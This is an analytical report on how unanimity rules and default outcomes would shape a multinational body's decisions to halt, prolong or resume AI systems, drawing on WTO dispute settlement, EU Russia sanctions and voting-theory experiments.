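# Unanimity Rules and the Default When Halting or Resuming AI Systems

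## What unanimity means and what counts as the default

Under a unanimity rule, a decision fails if any member of the deciding body votes against it. The Council of the EU's public explainer *Unanimity* lists foreign policy, EU membership and the harmonisation of indirect taxes among the matters that governments consider sensitive enough to decide this way. The same rule could govern a halt body, meaning a group of states, firms or officials with joint authority to halt AI systems and to allow them to resume. The rule's effect would depend on the default, which is what happens if the body makes no decision.

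Suppose a halt body has five members and acts only by unanimity. On Monday, the vote is 4 to 1 in favor of halting a running system, so the motion fails and the system keeps running. On Tuesday, the vote is 4 to 1 in favor of restarting another system, which the body halted some months ago. That motion also fails, and the system stays off. The dissenting member in each vote is a holdout, meaning a member whose refusal alone prevents a decision the others would take.

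In this report, a halt is an order that stops the training or operation of an AI system, temporarily or permanently. A pause is the state after a halt in which the system is stopped but may start again, and resumption is the restart.

### Unanimity, consensus and abstention

Bodies that require everyone's agreement differ in what they count as disagreement. Article IX:1 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (WTO) commits members to decide by consensus, which a footnote defines as no member present at the meeting formally objecting to the proposal. A member that dislikes a proposal therefore cannot block it by staying silent or missing the meeting. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki point out in *Silence in WTO* that members sometimes stay silent deliberately to signal their position.

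On paper, WTO members who cannot reach consensus are to vote under the same article, with one vote each and a majority of the votes cast deciding, unless the treaty provides otherwise. It does so for some decisions, such as adding a new agreement among a subset of members to the WTO's rulebook. Members can do this "exclusively by consensus", so they cannot use a vote to pass a blocked proposal. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making* describes a case from February 2025, when 66 members asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce and a handful of the WTO's 166 members blocked it. Procedural reform would not remove this power to block. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that new rules of procedure could introduce notice periods or silence procedures (a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline)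 but could not alter the definition in the footnote.

Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires unanimity for EU foreign policy decisions. Under the general voting rule in Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, abstentions do not prevent the adoption of acts that require unanimity. A government can also attach a formal declaration to its abstention. It then need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union, according to *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

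Whether a member votes no or abstains can decide the outcome. In September 2026 the EU had to renew its sanctions on some 3,000 people, companies and organisations that it accuses of supporting Russia's war in Ukraine or profiting from the Kremlin's policies. Latvia objected to a deal that would renew the sanctions but remove two businessmen from the list. According to Deutschlandfunk's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen bis 2029*, Latvia first blocked the deal and then abstained, and the deal passed. Belgium also abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

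*Are World Leaders Loss Averse?* (Gould and Rablen, 2018), an economic study of how governments design voting rules, uses a stricter definition of unanimity, under which every country must vote in favour and an abstention therefore blocks the decision. If four members of a five-member halt body vote to halt a system, and the fifth abstains because it has no view or cannot reach its capital in time, the four can halt the system under an EU-style rule but not under the strict one.

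### What follows from no decision

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, study rules that require more than a simple majority, the strictest of which is unanimity. In the familiar form of these rules, one option is the default and wins whenever no other option gets the required votes, even if nobody votes for it. They note that the default is usually the status quo, but logically it could be any option.

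Their notation makes the asymmetry in the five-member example easy to see. Write +1 for a vote that the system should be off and −1 for a vote that it should be on, and add up the five votes. If running is the default, the system goes off only when the sum is +5. If the pause is the default, it goes on only when the sum is −5. On Monday the sum was +3 and the system stayed on; on Tuesday it was −3 and the system stayed off. Now take a list of votes *v* and let *f*(*v*) be the outcome, again +1 for off and −1 for on. A rule treats the two options alike if reversing every vote reverses the outcome:

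*f*(−*v*) = −*f*(*v*)

Goodin and List call this condition symmetry; the mathematician Kenneth May, who used it in a 1952 theorem, called it neutrality. A unanimity rule with running as the default fails this condition because the system is on at both +3 and −3.

A halt body could try to keep the veto without favouring either option by requiring unanimity for both, so that the system may run only if all five members agree to run it and may stand idle only if all five agree to that. Goodin and List analyse symmetrical rules of this kind and find that they treat the options equally but produce many ties. A vote of 4 to 1, for example, gives no result. Goodin and List prove that a rule can have any two of a minority veto, symmetry and the absence of such ties, but not all three. A tie is tolerable for some questions, but an AI system is always either running or not. They accept that matters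 which cannot stay open need some supplementary mechanism. If a halt body's mechanism is a standing instruction about what to do after a tie, that instruction is itself a default.

In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, a 1975 critique of unanimous consent as a political ideal, Rae warned that if every outcome needed unanimity, people might find that they had "both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same".

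Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes an Occupy encampment where someone proposed a ban on smoking and the smokers blocked it. People would usually conclude that smoking stayed permitted, even though nobody had proposed to permit it and such a proposal would also have failed. Bruenig argues that the group needs a "theory of the default", and he tries out two. The first is that everything is allowed until the group bans it, which would also allow people to punch each other. The second is that everything is allowed unless it harms others. Second-hand smoke does harm others, so perhaps smoking needed permission all along, but then the default depends on evidence, which the members may also dispute. He concludes that nobody can construct a theory of the default without reopening the disagreement it was supposed to settle.

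That conclusion seems too strong for a body with a founding text. States can agree on a default when they set up the body, before anyone knows which systems it will consider, and that default then binds them when they disagree. Bruenig's second attempt is still a warning for AI. If the founding text said that safe systems run by default and dangerous ones stay off, the members would be left arguing over whether a given system is dangerous, which is probably what divided them in the first place.

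### When the default differs from the present state

The default can differ from the present state, although people often treat them as the same. In the five-member example they match, because the running system keeps running and the paused one stays paused. They differ when a measure has an end date. A 90-day pause is in force on day 89, but its default is resumption, because the system may restart on day 91 if the body does nothing.

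Reuters' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reported that the EU's asset freezes and travel bans were due to expire on 15 September unless all 27 member states renewed them. The governments could not agree on a six-month renewal in time, so they agreed on seven more days. The sanctions stayed fully in force that week, but by default they would still end unless every government agreed to renew them.

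Some domestic statutes work the same way. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observes that a significant part of the US legislative docket consists of statutes that terminate automatically unless Congress reauthorises them. *After the sunset* argues that permanent and temporary legislation differ only in "the default rule of termination". While both are in force, they may bind people in exactly the same way. Under the WTO treaty, members who waive another member's obligation must likewise set a date on which the waiver ends, and the obligation then returns by default.

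### To halt, to prolong, to resume

A halt body may therefore face three easily confused decisions: whether to halt a running system, whether to prolong a pause that is about to end, and whether to resume a system whose pause has no end date. The table shows the result of each motion under a unanimity rule if four members vote yes and one votes no.

| Motion | Present state | Default | Result of a 4 to 1 vote in favour |
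|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the system | Running | It keeps running | It runs |
| Prolong the pause | Paused until a set date | The pause ends | It may run again |
| Resume the system | Paused with no end date | The pause continues | It stays off |

Requiring unanimity to halt a running system and requiring it to prolong an existing halt both favor having the system on. In either case, members who want the system off must persuade all the others, and a single member who wants it on can prevail.

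When a system is off and the members must decide whether to leave it off or let it run, a split vote has opposite results depending on whether the motion is to "prolong" the pause or to "resume" the system. Prolonging the pause requires all five members to agree, so a split vote ends it, whereas resuming also requires all five, so a split vote leaves the pause in place. Whoever chooses the wording of the founding text therefore decides whether the pause's supporters or its opponents need everyone's consent.

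The wording of the motion has this effect only if it matches the legal position. If a pause has no end date, it continues even when a motion "to prolong" it fails, so the chair's wording changes nothing. If the founding text does not state whether pauses expire, both motions can fail, which leaves the members in the same position as those in Bruenig's camp.

Diplomats have chosen such wording deliberately. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council ended earlier sanctions but provided for their return. Each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, so a motion to restore sanctions would have needed the consent of Russia and China. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, reproduces the text adopted, under which a complaint from a party to the deal leads instead to a vote on whether "to continue in effect the terminations".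 Keeping the sanctions lifted therefore required the consent of the permanent members that might want them back. In September 2025 the Council rejected a Russian-Chinese draft to delay the sanctions' return by six months, and they returned. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) documents the vote.

### Bias in the rule and bias in the voter

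Psychologists and economists use "status quo bias" to mean something else, the tendency of individual people to stick with what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 economics students a questionnaire of decision problems in several versions. In one problem, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among investments. The neutral version presents all the investments as new options. In the other versions, the money is already in one of them, and the student decides whether to leave it there. Switching costs almost nothing, so a rational chooser should pick the same investment either way. Across the questionnaire, students chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement. Extrapolating from these results, the two economists estimated that an option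 chosen half the time in a neutral setting would be chosen 59 percent of the time as the status quo.

The finding has held up reasonably well. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original problems in two pre-registered experiments with just over 300 American participants each. They found the bias in three of the problems but no substantial support for it in the fourth, which was about choosing a car's colour.

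Some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's explanations would apply to officials on a halt body. People regret a bad outcome more when it results from their action than from their inaction. They also want to justify money already spent. The paper cites the investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once work had begun, even when safety flaws came to light during construction. An official who approved an expensive training run might reason the same way, and so might one who ordered a costly pause and would rather not admit that it was unnecessary.

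A unanimity rule favors the default even when the members have none of this psychological bias. Suppose that all five members of the halt body give no option credit for being the current one. If four conclude that the running system is too dangerous and one disagrees, the system keeps running. Better training for the members, or a more neutral briefing paper, would change the result only if it changed the fifth member's mind on the merits. A simple majority rule favors neither option, though the members may still prefer whatever is already in place.

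The two biases can also favour different outcomes. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", and for most purposes these are the same. They differ when a pause has an end date, because doing nothing ends the pause, while maintaining the current decision takes a vote. The unanimity rule then favours resumption, but it is unclear which way the psychological bias would push the members, and the experiments did not test this.

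The psychology may nevertheless influence the rules. Gould and Rablen argue that leaders who fear losses more than they value gains will design voting systems with too much power to block. They modelled the bargain that EU leaders struck in 2007 over majority voting in the Council and estimated that the leaders must have weighed losses about 4.4 times as heavily as gains to choose the rule they did. Most studies of ordinary people find a figure near two. The estimate comes from one model of one negotiation, so it warrants caution. The model also assumes that a failed motion leaves things as they are, which is why Gould and Rablen can describe unanimity as the only rule under which no country ever suffers a loss. That no longer holds when a measure has an end date, because a member that relies on a pause can lose it if another member refuses to extend it.

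## Why one refusal is enough to keep the default

Take a body of *n* members that needs *q* yes votes, its quota, to move away from the default. If *y* members vote yes, the result is

change if *y* ≥ *q*, default if *y* < *q*.

If all *n* members vote and a change needs *q* votes to pass, opponents can stop it with *n* − *q* + 1 votes. In a body of 27, the size of the EU, a simple majority is 14, and opponents also need 14 votes to keep the default. Under unanimity, *q* equals *n*, so opponents need only one vote, however many members the body has.

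### The odds of everyone agreeing

Suppose each of *n* members independently agrees to a proposal with probability *p*. The probability that they all agree is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this probability when *p* is 0.99. The last column shows the probability that the proposal passes under a rule that allows one refusal, which is *p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹.

| Members | Chance of passing if all must agree | Chance of passing if one may refuse |
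|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 27 (the EU) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 166 (the WTO) | 0.19 | 0.50 |

For an even chance of unanimity among 166 members, each would have to be about 99.6 percent likely to agree.

Real votes are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. If all the members follow the same expert report, and it persuades them 99 times in 100, a change passes 99 times in 100 whatever the size of the body. If instead no two members ever refuse the same proposal, each member blocks a different one in 100, and 27 members together block 27 in 100. So if we know only that each member agrees 99 percent of the time, the chance of unanimity could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.99 among 27 members, and anywhere from 0 to 0.99 among 166. Allies who vote together raise that chance.

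The probability *p* may depend on the rule. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, point out that a member might agree more readily under unanimity to avoid being the one that blocks the proposal, or less readily because its refusal now gives it bargaining power. In a model by Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, a member under unanimity is also generally more willing to vote yes when the others are more likely to do so. The formula is best read as a measure of how demanding the rule is before bargaining begins.

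### Members with different aims

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or institution that must agree before a change can happen. Under a unanimity rule, every member is a veto player. How hard it is to change anything then depends on what the members want as well as how many there are.

Suppose a halt body must set the length of a pause, and its founding text sets a default of 30 days if the members decide nothing. Three members want 50, 60 and 80 days, and each accepts any length closer to its ideal than 30 days is. The member who wants 50 accepts anything between 30 and 70. The other two also accept that whole range, so any length in it could pass. A fourth member then joins who wants 35 days and accepts only lengths between 30 and 40, so the range shrinks to those. Then a fifth joins who wants 20 days. It accepts only lengths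 below 30, which all the others reject, so no change can pass.

If the only newcomer had wanted 55 days, the original range would not have changed, because that member would accept everything the first three accept. Tsebelis argues that, in general, adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes everyone accepts or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Twenty-seven governments with similar preferences may therefore find it easier to agree on a change than two governments with opposing ones.

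The default matters as much as the membership. In the late 1970s, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed votes on public spending in which voters could accept an official's proposed budget or fall back on a fixed amount. They called this default the reversion point. The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the more they will accept to avoid it, and an official who controls the proposal can exploit that.

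Suppose the five-member body had the same members, but its founding text provided for no pause unless they all agreed on one. The member who wants 20 days would now accept any pause under 40, since even 39 days is closer to its ideal than zero. The others would accept that range too, whereas before there was no change that all five would accept. If only the member who wants 60 days could make proposals, it could propose 39 days and get them.

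A default makes more agreements possible in this way only if it is bad for every member. With these five members, any default between 20 and 80 days is permanent, because the member who wants 20 rejects anything longer and the member who wants 80 rejects anything shorter. Drafters of a founding text who hope that an unpleasant default will force the members to decide therefore need one that every member dislikes.

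### What a holdout can charge

Members who want a change can also pay those who object to accept it. Suppose a change would give four members of a five-member body 10 each and cost the fifth member 1, for a net gain of 39. Without a payment, the fifth member votes no and the change fails.

The fifth voter would vote yes for any payment above 1, and the other four would together pay anything below 40 rather than lose the change. The voting rule doesn't determine the payment within that range, so the fifth might get 2 and leave the others 38 between them, or get 39 and leave them 1. The upper limit depends on what the others stand to gain, not on what the fifth would lose. If the default became twice as bad for the four, so that each would gain 20 from the change, the fifth could ask for up to 80, although it would still lose only 1. Under a rule that needed four votes out of five, the fifth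 could not demand any payment and would bear its loss.

A holdout may agree in exchange for a concession other than money. In September 2026, EU governments took the businessman Alisher Usmanov off their sanctions list so that they could renew the rest.

The economist Joel Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity can block projects that greatly benefit a majority and slightly harm a minority, as in this example. Miller and Vanberg reply that if the total gain is positive, there must be some version of the project that compensates the losers and that everyone could support. This holds only if the members have something to pay with and can agree on how much. The four also have vetoes, and any of them can pretend to be reluctant. If two members each insist on a net gain of 25, their demands exceed the 39 available, and a change that could have benefited everyone fails.

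### Protection from action and from inaction

Unanimity's best-known defenders, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, were aware of this problem. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) imagines a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes he will be on. As Miller and Vanberg explain the argument, that person should consider two costs. External costs are the harm he suffers from collective decisions that go against him. They are highest if any single member can act for the whole group and fall to zero under unanimity, because he can refuse anything that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. They are lowest if one member can decide alone and highest under unanimity, where everyone can withhold consent to get a better deal. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs.

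If reaching agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would be the best rule for every question. Because it does, Buchanan and Tullock thought that people would sensibly accept smaller majorities for many decisions and keep the most demanding rules for those that could do a member great harm. They also expected the time and effort to rise with the size of the group, and to rise faster when the rule requires more members to agree. On this reasoning, unanimity may suit small groups, and the case for it is stronger in a halt body of five than in one of 166.

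Buchanan and Tullock defined external costs as coming from decisions that change things. In his critique of consensual decision, Rae objects that inaction can harm members too, and that a veto doesn't protect them from it. If a running system endangers four members and they cannot stop it because the fifth refuses, unanimity has protected the fifth from a small loss and left the four with a large one.

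Suppose five members vote on a change, and each is equally likely to want it or oppose it, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a member who opposes the change can always block it, but a member who wants it gets it only if the other four do too, which happens one time in 16. On average, a member gets the outcome it did not want about 47 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent if four votes are enough and 31 percent under a simple majority. This calculation assumes that unwanted change and unwanted inaction are equally bad, which may not be true when the decision concerns a dangerous system.

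Buchanan and Tullock answer that members harmed by the default can pay the holdout to agree to change it. The default then determines who has to pay. In the earlier example, four members would each gain 10 from halting a system and the fifth would lose 1. If the system runs by default, the four must compensate the fifth for halting it. If it is off by default, the fifth would have to compensate the four for running it, and will not try because running it is worth only 1 to the fifth. When bargaining works, the system ends up off in both cases, but in the first the endangered members have paid for their own safety. When bargaining fails, the system runs in the first case and stays off in the second, so the effect of the default depends largely on how often such bargains fail.

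### Refusing for a better offer

Miller and Vanberg tested whether unanimity makes people harder to satisfy. They put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20. In each round, every student proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal had failed, the sum shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed three. The students played 15 such games, with new partners each time.

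In the standard theory of this game, groups agree immediately under either rule. A student who refuses can expect a third of the remaining 90 percent in the next round, so an offer of 30 percent of the current sum, or slightly more, should be enough to win that student's vote. In the experiment, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Unanimity requires one more yes vote, which by itself would lower the pass rate, but individual students also refused more often. When the offer was at the level the theory predicts, 64 percent refused it under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. Students responded to more generous offers the same way under both rules.

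Their explanation is that refusal is risky under majority rule. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of the proposals under that rule gave one student nothing, so anyone who held out for more could be the one left out. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, and almost every proposal gave each student at least 30 percent, as Buchanan and Tullock's defence would suggest. The pattern in the individual refusals is more persuasive than the gap in pass rates. That gap is only just statistically significant, and the test probably overstates the evidence because it assumed that results within a session were independent.

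A member can also use a refusal to signal that he needs a better offer. In Piazolo and Vanberg's model, a proposer has at most two chances to win the votes of two other members, and needs both votes under unanimity but only one under majority rule. Each of the two privately knows whether the default is worth a little or a lot to him, and so how much he needs in order to agree. If the first proposal fails, the talks may end there. Under unanimity, a member who votes no seems to need more and gets a better offer if there is a second proposal, so even a member who would be content with little has a reason to refuse. Under majority rule, voting no for this reason is a mistake, because the proposer turns to the member who seems to need less.

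Suppose the total to divide is 1, the default is worth 0.1 to one type of member and 0.4 to the other, and the talks have a 90 percent chance of continuing after a first failure. Under majority rule, the proposer offers enough to win one vote for certain, and the first proposal always passes. Under unanimity, she needs both votes, and securing them for certain would take most of the total. She instead offers one member 0.4 and the other an amount that only the 0.1 type would accept. This proposal fails half the time. If the talks continue, she offers 0.4 to the member who refused and takes the same gamble on the other. The talks end without agreement in 27.5 percent of cases, and in every one of them an agreement would have benefited everyone. The comparison between the rules reverses for a narrow range of other values, but Piazolo and Vanberg describe the conditions for that as extremely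 restrictive.

Some members refuse before they have seen a proposal. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators can gain by limiting their own options, for instance by announcing a demand so publicly that they cannot back down without embarrassment. A recent example comes from NATO, which admits new members only if every existing member agrees. In 2022, the Turkish president took a public stance before Finland and Sweden applied to join, and observers saw it as an attempt to extract concessions, according to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023).

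In the model, each member begins every round by announcing the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds the member with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the member finds an excuse to back down, such as new evidence that undermines its stated reasons. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the others vote.

Suppose three members must agree unanimously, each commitment holds with probability 0.9, and each round of delay destroys a tenth of the value. The members can settle into a pattern where each demands about 58 percent of the total. A proposer can meet one such demand but not two, so a deal has to wait until at least one of the other members backs down. Both of their commitments hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about four rounds in five end without a deal, and delay destroys roughly 30 percent of the value on average. All three would be better off if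 everyone asked for less, but no member would gain by doing so alone.

With these numbers, the members could also settle into modest demands and agree at once. That becomes harder as membership grows. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that prompt agreement is stable only if commitments hold with probability of at least (1/2) raised to the power 1/(*n* − 2). This minimum is 0.5 for three members, 0.79 for five and 0.97 for 27. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to back down, so each of the others is tempted to raise its demand to capture the share this frees. Even in the fastest stable pattern, expected delay grows with the number of members.

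In the model, delay disappears under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree. The others can leave out a member who demands too much, so members undercut each other until no demand is high enough to be worth resisting. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, a later version of the paper, Miettinen and Vanberg call unanimity "uniquely inefficient".

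Such a sharp break is probably due partly to the assumptions. The model concerns a sum of money from which everyone can gain, and any member can replace any other in a deal. A halt body may not be able to leave a member out so easily. If the data centre that runs the system is in the state that refuses, that state would have to carry out an order passed by the other four of the five members. The models also leave out members who refuse for reasons unrelated to what they are offered, such as doubt that the change is wise.

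### Refusing out of doubt

*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) studies groups whose members have different evidence about whether a change is a good idea. Most members want whatever is best for the group, but some may prefer the default regardless of the facts. The paper compares simple majority and unanimity with a third rule, under which members can vote yes, vote no or veto, and the change passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. One veto is still enough to keep the default, but members can also express doubt by voting no, which doesn't block the change on its own.

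*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) tested the theory with 864 participants in Bonn. A computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar, each with 100 balls. In the main setting, 70 of the balls in each jar matched its colour. Each member of a group of nine saw one ball from the chosen jar and voted without talking to the others, and everyone earned more if the group named the right jar. Red was the default, so under unanimity the group could choose blue only if all nine voted for it.

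Under unanimity, a player who has drawn a red ball can change the result by refusing to vote blue only if the other eight all vote blue. If they vote according to their own balls, all eight drew blue, and eight blue balls against one red make the blue jar about 377 times as likely as the red. She should therefore vote blue, against her own evidence. But if all players with red balls reason this way, nobody reveals a doubt, and the group may choose blue when most of the balls drawn were red. In theory, players with red balls end up choosing at random, refusing 23 percent of the time, and the group often chooses blue when it shouldn't and often fails to choose it when it should.

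In the experiment, players with red balls refused 47 percent of the time, though some always refused and others never did. In the second half of the rounds, groups chose the wrong jar in 38.3 percent of cases under unanimity, 12.7 percent under majority rule with a veto and 12.3 percent under simple majority. In almost all the extra mistakes under unanimity, groups kept the default when the change was right. Bouton and colleagues also used the players' voting patterns to simulate groups in which five of the nine balls were blue. Under unanimity, only 4 percent of those groups correctly chose blue.

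Unanimity did much better when one contrary signal was enough to change the best decision. In another setting, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red ones, so even one red ball among nine made the red jar the better guess. Groups erred 10.0 percent of the time under unanimity, 13.3 percent with the separate veto, and 29.3 percent under simple majority. The difference between unanimity and the separate veto was not statistically significant. A member of a halt body who has discovered a serious hidden flaw in a system may have evidence of this kind. Strict unanimity gives that member only the same vote as someone with a vague worry, who has no such evidence.

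The labels on the ballot also affected how often players made mistakes. In one version of majority rule with a veto, the experimenters relabelled the plain no as "abstain" and the veto as "red". The options had the same effects as before, but mistakes rose to 36.3 percent, partly because more players with red balls pressed the button that matched their colour, accidentally vetoing. The three economists doubt that experienced diplomats would be misled by the labels, but think a less practised committee might be.

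Letting members abstain does not solve the problem by itself. Bouton and colleagues observe that if a change needs only the absence of objections, an abstention has the same effect as a yes. Under the WTO's consensus rule, a doubtful member can therefore only stay silent or block the change. The separate veto works better because the change also needs a minimum number of yes votes, which doubtful members can withhold.

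Unlike the laboratory groups, real delegations can talk before they vote. Members who all want the same thing could then pool their evidence and reach the right answer under either rule. Bouton and colleagues note that this fails when members differ enough in how much they mind each kind of mistake, because some then have a reason to distort what they report. The separate veto also does not weaken a holdout who benefits from the default. In the theory, members who prefer the default regardless of the evidence always use the veto, just as they would under unanimity.

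## When running is the default, one member can block a halt

If a halt body's founding text lets AI systems run until every member agrees to stop them, the member that gains most from a system can block a halt on its own, without having to show that the system is safe.

Governments have worked under this default in other fields. For decades, a state that broke world trade rules could keep doing so by rejecting the ruling against it. In the EU today, trade with Russia in a given product stays legal until all 27 governments agree to restrict it.

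### How losing states blocked rulings

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, took effect in 1948. When one member accused another of breaking GATT rules, a panel of trade experts, usually three or five, heard the case and wrote a ruling. The ruling became legally binding only if the members, including the losing state, adopted it by consensus. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) explains that a defendant could veto every step, from the appointment of the panel to the authorisation of trade sanctions for non-compliance. If the members made no decision, the disputed measure stayed in force.

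The United States used this power several times. A 1984 US law let grape-growers file complaints about subsidised wine imports, although GATT rules allowed such complaints only from the industry that made the same or a similar product. The European Community challenged the law, and a panel ruled in its favour. The United States blocked the panel's report in April 1986 (Raghavan, 1986, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Report Against It*), and members did not adopt it until 1992. Another panel found that Section 337 of the US tariff act discriminated against imported goods in patent disputes. By June 1989 the United States had blocked that panel's report all five times it came up for adoption (Raghavan, 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*). Members adopted it that November.

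How often this worked for losing states depends on the period. Hudec, who served on five trade panels, gives provisional figures for 1990 to 1995, when members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings, including six of the last nine. The earlier record is much better. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints filed between 1948 and 1989. Of these, 88 led to a ruling, 68 of them in favour of the complaining state. They could establish what happened next in 67 cases. In 37, the defendant removed the measure in response to the ruling. In eight more the measure ended for other reasons, in 15 the complaining state got part of what it wanted, and in seven the ruling failed.

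A report can go unadopted without being blocked. Hudec and colleagues found 17 panel rulings on which the full membership never acted, usually because the parties had already settled. But a count of rulings leaves out at least nine cases in which a state dropped a valid complaint before a ruling because it did not expect the procedure to work.

Every defendant could escape a ruling by vetoing it, yet for a long time this did little damage. Hudec attributes this to governments wanting a working legal order and pressing each other to comply, even with rulings that the loser had vetoed. That changed after 1990, once governments had agreed in outline on a new system without the veto. Blocking a ruling no longer endangered a procedure they would need later, so he calls these vetoes "free". His explanation fits the timing, though disputes had also been growing harder and more political for years.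 In October 1993, GATT's director-general told members that disputes were increasing while fewer were being resolved (Raghavan 1993).

If Hudec is right, the veto is least dangerous when every member expects to need the body again. The members of a halt body may not expect this. A government that expected its AI system to give it a lasting lead over the other members could think it had nothing to lose by vetoing a halt.

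### Reverse consensus

GATT members declined to abolish the veto in December 1988. According to Hudec, the prevailing view was that the procedure worked better when defendants took part voluntarily, and that forcing rulings on governments not ready to accept them would achieve little.

Within a year they had changed their minds, mainly because of pressure from the United States. In 1988 Congress had expanded a law calling for trade sanctions against countries the US government itself judged to be breaking the rules. Other members protested. The United States replied that GATT's procedure was too slow and too weak to protect its trade, and complained particularly about the veto, which it was using that same year to protect Section 337. The others then offered to accept a stronger procedure if the United States would stop punishing them on its own authority. Members of a halt body who cannot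 stop a system that frightens them might also act outside the body, for example by cutting off the supply of chips.

The new procedure took effect with the WTO in 1995. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members still decide by consensus in the WTO's usual sense. The drafters changed the question that needs consensus, at three points:

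1. Under Article 6.1, a state that asks for a panel gets one, at the latest at the second meeting where its request is on the agenda, unless the members decide by consensus not to set it up.
2. Under Article 16.4, the members adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless one of the parties appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it.
3. Under Article 17.14, the members adopt the ruling on an appeal within 30 days unless they decide by consensus not to. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal whose judges the members appoint by ordinary consensus.

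Under this arrangement, known as reverse consensus, a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. The winning state is also a member, so it can block a motion to reject the ruling by attending the meeting and objecting.

| Rules | What needs consensus | Who can prevent it alone | Result if the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT before 1995 | Adopting the ruling | The losing state | The ruling does not bind |
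| WTO since 1995 | Rejecting the ruling | The winning state | The ruling binds |

The governments were more or less the same as before, and each could still block a consensus; only the default had changed. According to Hudec, the vetoes stopped once the WTO opened, and governments brought about 30 cases a year in its first three years, compared with about 16 a year from 1990 to 1993. The new default may not explain all of the increase, because the 1994 treaties also created many new obligations to complain about, including in new fields such as services and intellectual property. Hudec also expected governments to defy some rulings under the new system, as they had under the old one, even though reverse consensus makes rulings binding.

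A halt body could adopt the WTO's reverse consensus rule, so that an order to halt takes effect unless all members reject it. The effect would depend heavily on who may issue the order. A WTO member can force an inquiry by itself, but it cannot dictate the result. The panellists who decide the case may not be citizens of either party unless both parties agree, and they may not take instructions from their governments. Without a neutral panel to issue the order, any one of the five members could stop any system by demanding it.

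### New sanctions against Russia

Since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the EU has restricted trade with Russia in numbered packages, which the European Commission proposes to the governments. Extending existing measures is a separate decision. EU leaders agreed to an extension at their June 2026 summit even though Bulgaria was threatening to block new measures, according to NV's *Лідери ЄС погодили продовження санкцій проти Росії ще на рік* (2026).

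On 18 June, Prime Minister Rumen Radev told journalists that Bulgaria would veto the EU's 21st package of sanctions against Russia if Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, stayed on the proposed sanctions list. He also mentioned fertiliser supplies and spare parts for the Sofia metro, according to *Bulgaria Will Veto Sanctions Against Russia if the Russian Patriarch Remains*, by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. Radev also objected to sanctioning Vagit Alekperov, the founder of the oil company Lukoil. Lukoil was claiming €3 billion from Bulgaria over the state's takeover of its refinery at Burgas, and Radev argued that sanctioning Alekperov would hurt Bulgaria itself. EU ambassadors removed both names on 12 July (Liboreiro, *EU fails again to sanction Patriarch Kirill as Bulgaria slaps veto*, 2026). The next day, Bulgaria's foreign minister said that her country was ready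 to support the package (European Pravda, *Bulgaria confirms Russian Patriarch Kirill removed from EU's 21st Russia sanctions package*, 2026).

Hungary had already blocked Kirill's listing once, in 2022. EU officials revived it in the spring of 2026 because a new Hungarian government seemed willing to let it through, but Bulgaria then blocked it. Waiting for a holdout to leave office works only if no other member is willing to refuse.

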